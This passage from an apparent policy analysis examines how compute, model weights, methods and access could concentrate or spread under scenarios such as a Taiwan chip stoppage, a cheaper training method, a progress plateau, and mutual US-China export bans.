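- The lag grows over several generations of models, including unreleased ones, on long tasks that have no maximum score.
- Each new model speeds up the leader's research by more than the previous one did, while followers see smaller gains.
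- The leader's revenue pays for a growing share of the world's compute, and its need for outside investment falls.
- The delay between internal use and public release gets longer.
- Followers that obtain more chips or better methods still fall further behind.

So far the evidence is mixed. AI contributes more to research at Anthropic and OpenAI than it did a year ago, and the leading laboratories' share of compute is probably rising, but published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind show no clear trend.

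Outsiders can't check most of these signs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The share of research spending that goes to running AI agents is one of the main inputs to the paper's calculation, but it is unknown. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary. The evaluators would need similar access to at least one competitor to tell whether a lead is compounding.

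## Triggers in combination: four hypothetical cases

An embargo, a more efficient training method, a plateau and a growing lead can overlap, and one can weaken another. For example, a method that trains the same model on a tenth of the chips makes a chip embargo less effective. Several groups have written scenarios that combine such events, but they disagree about which variables matter most.

### Three published sets of scenarios

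*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures, which were tested and revised in 26 interviews. It assumes that someone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task people can. In four futures several actors race closely to develop AGI, and in the other four one actor leads. Each group of four has one future that strengthens the United States, one that strengthens its adversaries, one that weakens both and one in which development stops.

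Pavel and colleagues call the centralisation of development perhaps the most crucial factor, and expect cheaper training to reduce it and chip controls to increase it. But a scenario they call decentralised isn't always a diffuse regime. They count "Cold War 2" as decentralised because two rivals are racing, even though only large firms and states can afford to develop AGI, and the United States and China crowd out everyone else. They leave out plateaus because they assume that AGI is possible and will transform society.

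Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, arrange five scenarios by the speed of progress and the concentration of development. In "Plateau", progress slows and capable models spread to phones and laptops. In "Big AI", three American companies end up with roughly 85% of the world market for advanced systems. The scenarios come from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that started with nine yes-or-no questions about the future. These allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so it had to discard most of them. Some of its choices affect who ends up in control:

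- It left out powerful open-weight models that cause no large-scale misuse, although it did not consider them unlikely.
- It dismissed as unrealistic an American-Chinese arms race in which AI does not yet speed up its own development.
- It treated the loss of Taiwanese chips as a cause of other changes, so Taiwan is not one of the nine questions.

The selection of these cases is partly why powerful open models appear to lead to disaster and rivalry appears to fade when progress slows.

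Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student, wrote a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Kritik Bakış reprinted as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It describes eight possible worlds, which differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence or levels off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The ease of copying matters most for ownership, because it determines how much a country gains from secrecy and chip controls. The essay is about American strategy, so it treats other countries mainly as partners or markets and says little about their own choices.

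None of the three sets includes estimates of how likely its scenarios are, and CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) notes that AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China has received comparatively little rigorous attention. The sets are therefore more useful for finding combinations to examine than for forecasting. They also focus more on who develops the best models than on who owns the chips or can cut off access, and these can be different actors.

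### Taiwanese chip production stops

Suppose a war or blockade stops all Taiwanese chip production at the start of 2027, and nobody outside China replaces it for four years.

According to Domino Theory, TSMC makes nearly all of America's AI compute in Taiwan, and until recent years it made China's too. Vision of Humanity, a conflict research site, reports that Taiwan recently had 92% of the world's most advanced logic-chip capacity but made only a fifth of all semiconductors. In TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand*, TSMC's head, C.C. Wei, says a new plant takes two to three years to build and another year or two to expand production. Rebuilding this capacity from scratch would therefore take three to five years, and probably longer if TSMC's engineers could not leave Taiwan.

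The shortage would begin quickly. In an earnings call quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, TSMC's Wei said AI data centres were short of chips, not power. Amazon's warehouses of uninstalled chips suggest this is no longer true everywhere, so some owners could keep expanding for a while. After that, control of computing would depend on who already had chips.

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to add 23 million in 2026 and Huawei 880,000, which would bring the total to about 44 million. Roughly 2.8 million of these would be in China, counting smuggled chips but not those that Chinese companies rent abroad. If a tenth of all chips fail each year, China's share after four years depends on Huawei's output.

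| Huawei's yearly output during the stoppage | China's share at the start | China's share after four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 6% | 15% |
| Doubles every year | 6% | 50% |

These figures leave out 2026 chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, so China's real share would probably start lower. Huawei is also unlikely to double its output four years in a row, because it is short of memory chips.

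A stoppage would therefore leave most computing power with its current owners, especially the American hyperscalers. This result would reverse if China could expand its chip production quickly while everyone else waited. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would disrupt Chinese plants less than Taiwanese ones, but that the United States could keep its lead if China still relied on foreign chips when the war began.

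Plants outside Taiwan would strengthen the American position. If the 8% of advanced capacity located there could produce 8% of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would supply 1.8 million H100-equivalents a year, twice what Huawei makes. According to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, TSMC's ventures in the United States, Japan and Germany are already producing wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits. But finished AI chips also need packaging, which TSMC finds even harder to expand, and high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea.

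A war could disrupt that memory supply as well. Insurance Journal (2026) reports estimates that a war would cut first-year GDP by 23% in South Korea, 14.7% in Japan, 11% in China, 10.9% in the European Union and 6.6% in the United States. A blockade would cost less. Vision of Humanity puts the first-year loss at 2.8% of world output and about 7% of China's. These estimates are very rough, but they all imply a deep recession, in which the hyperscalers would earn less from advertising and shopping.

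In the other layers, a stoppage would have these effects:

- **Weights.** Anyone could still download open-weight models, but few newcomers could get the chips to run the largest ones.
- **Methods.** Better algorithms would become the main source of progress. Without cheaper chips, compute efficiency would improve threefold a year instead of 4.2-fold, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would trail by 2.1 years instead of 1.6.
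- **Access.** Cloud companies would have to choose between customers and their own research. Smaller ones that now look close to bankruptcy could charge far more for the chips they had.
- **Legal power.** A government could order data centres on its territory to serve its army or hospitals first, and a foreign owner could not buy replacements for the chips it lost.

AI development would slow but not stop. In the "Hot War" ending by Özcan and colleagues, the plants of Taiwan's leading chipmaker explode during a Chinese invasion. The Centre for Future Generations assumes that training compute keeps growing afterwards, but more slowly, which is plausible because owners outside China would still have about 41 million H100-equivalents to train on.

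### One method cuts training costs tenfold

In this case, the biggest spender discovers a method that trains any model for a tenth of the previous cost. It works equally well at every scale, running a model costs the same as before, and budgets don't change. At the usual 4.2-fold yearly improvement, a tenfold saving equals about 1.6 years of progress.

If the leader publishes the method, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget can immediately afford to train a model as good as the leader's previous best, 1.6 years sooner than it otherwise could. But the leader also uses the method to train a much better model. How long others need to match it depends on their budget and on how long the method stays secret.

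| Follower's budget | Published at once | Secret for one year | Secret permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 0 | 1 year | 1.6 years |
| A tenth | 1.6 years | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| A thousandth | 4.8 years | 4.8 years | 6.4 years |

Keeping the method secret for a year delays only the leader's closest rivals. A developer with a tenth of the budget couldn't have afforded the new model within that year anyway, so the secret delays that developer only if it lasts more than 1.6 years. Secrets may rarely last that long. In "Decentralised mayhem", the second ending of the Plateau scenario, rivals hire away the leader's researchers, and an open-weight developer matches the leader's breakthrough within four months.

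Publishing the new method would weaken several existing limits on AI. The November 2026 rule restricts Chinese companies to about 750 H100s in one foreign data centre. The largest Chinese training run would take just over a year on those chips, but less than six weeks with the method. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵, so it would fall below the operations threshold in China's draft export controls. Governments could lower the thresholds, but they would then have to supervise many more developers.

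Sullivan and Feldman argue that chip controls would be less compelling but still buy time if rivals caught up because methods spread, and would be essentially useless if a rival had its own competitive chips. A cheaper training method alone would not give China those chips, which it would still need to serve the new models to users, so American cloud companies would keep much of their advantage in access.

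A permanent secret has the opposite effect on the methods layer. For training, it helps the leader as much as owning ten times as many chips would, but it doesn't show up in any count of who owns compute. The leader could also train with fewer chips and use the rest to serve customers.

Both results depend on who benefits from the method. If a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget discovered it and kept it secret, that developer would catch up with the leader, so secrecy would spread control. Publication would concentrate control if the method worked much better in large training runs. If the leader got a tenfold saving and small developers got a twofold saving, the small developers' lag would grow by ln 5 / ln 4.2, or about 1.1 years.

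### Progress stalls while chip controls stay in force

The Centre for Future Generations discarded the combination of slow progress and an escalating arms race. In its Plateau scenario, talk of an arms race has largely faded by late 2026. But the United States introduced its chip controls before AI could do much research, and it might keep them during a plateau. Sullivan and Feldman allow for this in two worlds where AI levels off but China still races for the frontier.

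Suppose that for three years no developer can build a better model than today's best, but better algorithms still make that model cheaper to train and run. The controls stop China from getting any new foreign chips, and its own chips don't get cheaper.

Training costs in China would then fall threefold a year, or 27-fold over the three years. A developer with a 27th of the leader's budget could therefore build the best possible model before the stall ended. The strongest Chinese developers already trail by only about six months, so they would probably catch up well before then. In the weights and methods layers, the controls would do little more than delay smaller Chinese developers.

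The controls would restrict access for longer, because China would have fewer chips to run the models on. Giving each of China's 1.4 billion people an AI agent that generates a million tokens a day would take about 16 million H100s, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for 100 million people. At Tadepalli's estimate of a 2.5-fold yearly fall in running costs, the same service would need about one million after three years. China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents within its borders at the end of 2025, so by the end of the stall it could probably offer this service to everyone without getting any more foreign chips.

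This works only if the amount of use is fixed. If armies or research laboratories keep benefiting from running more agents at once, a country with ten times as many chips keeps a tenfold advantage even though both sides have the same model. The controls would then still matter in the fields where governments care about them most.

A long stall could also weaken the controls politically. American companies would have less reason to buy chips for training larger models, so Nvidia would probably press harder for permission to sell to China. Huawei would have three more years to improve its products, and it wouldn't need to match Nvidia to run models that had stopped getting better. It would be more like the American makers of synthetic rubber, who had to replace a material that hardly changed.

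More open models could in turn lead to new legal limits. In "Decentralised mayhem", a research collective gets past the safeguards of an open-weight model. Uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for a wave of cyberattacks. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and small businesses have to pay closed providers for protection. In the other ending, "A bright winter", the attacks remain manageable and AI becomes widely available. Which ending follows a stall depends on how well people defend themselves against models that everyone has.

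In this case, China can catch up only if algorithms keep improving. If they stalled too, costs in China would stay almost the same for three years, while chip prices elsewhere fell by a factor of about 2.7. The controls would then preserve the gap in both training and running models. Even if algorithms did keep improving, some of the gap could reopen once extra chips again produced better models.

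### The United States and China both stop exporting their best models

In the last case, the US and Chinese governments both forbid their companies to offer new frontier models abroad, either online or for download. Neither makes exceptions at first. Foreign users keep the weights they already have, which are about six months behind the frontier, and can still buy chips.

Access to the newest models is then limited to two countries. Tugendhat argues in *The New Bipolar World of AI* that power is already concentrating in the United States and China. He defines AI sovereignty as the ability to design, train, operate, secure and deploy such systems, and doesn't count access to someone else's tools. By this standard, hardly any third country was sovereign before the closure, but many could get good models. Now each would have three main options.

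| Choice | Lag behind the frontier | Who could still cut the country off |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using downloaded weights | Six months, plus a year for each year of closure | Suppliers of chips and cloud services |
| Negotiate access from one side | Probably short | That side's government |
| Build models with other countries | About 1.6 years with a tenth of the leader's budget | Partners and chip suppliers |

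Old weights are the best independent option at first, but they fall more than 1.6 years behind the frontier after about 1.1 years. If the closure lasts longer than that, a joint project with a tenth of the leader's budget does better, provided its members already have the chips and staff and that methods still spread. In practice, its members would probably need another year or two to get started.

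The cost would be manageable for a large group of countries. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy 100,000 H100s for about five months, running at 40% of their peak speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $700 million. If the final run were a tenth of all research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, the total would be about $7 billion, plus salaries and data. France, Germany and Japan could afford this together, but most countries could not afford it alone.

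Many governments would therefore try to negotiate. In the "Arms Race" scenario by Özcan and colleagues, China stops publishing weights and the United States threatens to withdraw its AI products from Europe after a quarrel. European leaders soften their statements because their economies depend on those products. Real countries that received access could face similar pressure. The American order of June 2026 similarly restored access to "certain trusted partners" before others.

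Some third countries also have something to bargain with, such as the Netherlands' lithography machines, South Korea's memory and Taiwan's chip plants. Pavel and colleagues point out that the United States doesn't control the semiconductor supply chain alone and can't keep AI inputs from its adversaries without help from allies. Governments that could no longer use American models would have less reason to enforce American chip controls.

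The closure might not last. Suppose third countries would spend *M* a year on frontier models, and each of the two governments values withholding its own models at *S*. While both sell, they share the market, so a government gives up about *M*/2 by closing. Once both have closed, the first to reopen could earn all of *M*, so each stays closed only if *S* is greater than *M*. Withholding may also become more valuable once the rival withholds too, because third countries then have no other supplier, so neither government is certain to reopen. But both want other countries to rely on their technology, and selective exports to friendly states seem more likely than a complete ban.

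If both stayed closed, a third centre of development could form within several years, as France built up its cotton-spinning industry behind Napoleon's blockade. Control would spread further if that centre published its weights, though its models would probably remain a year or more behind. This all depends on third countries being able to buy chips. If Washington withheld chips as well, these countries would have to rely on those they already had and whatever Huawei could spare, and most would have little choice but to accept one side's terms.
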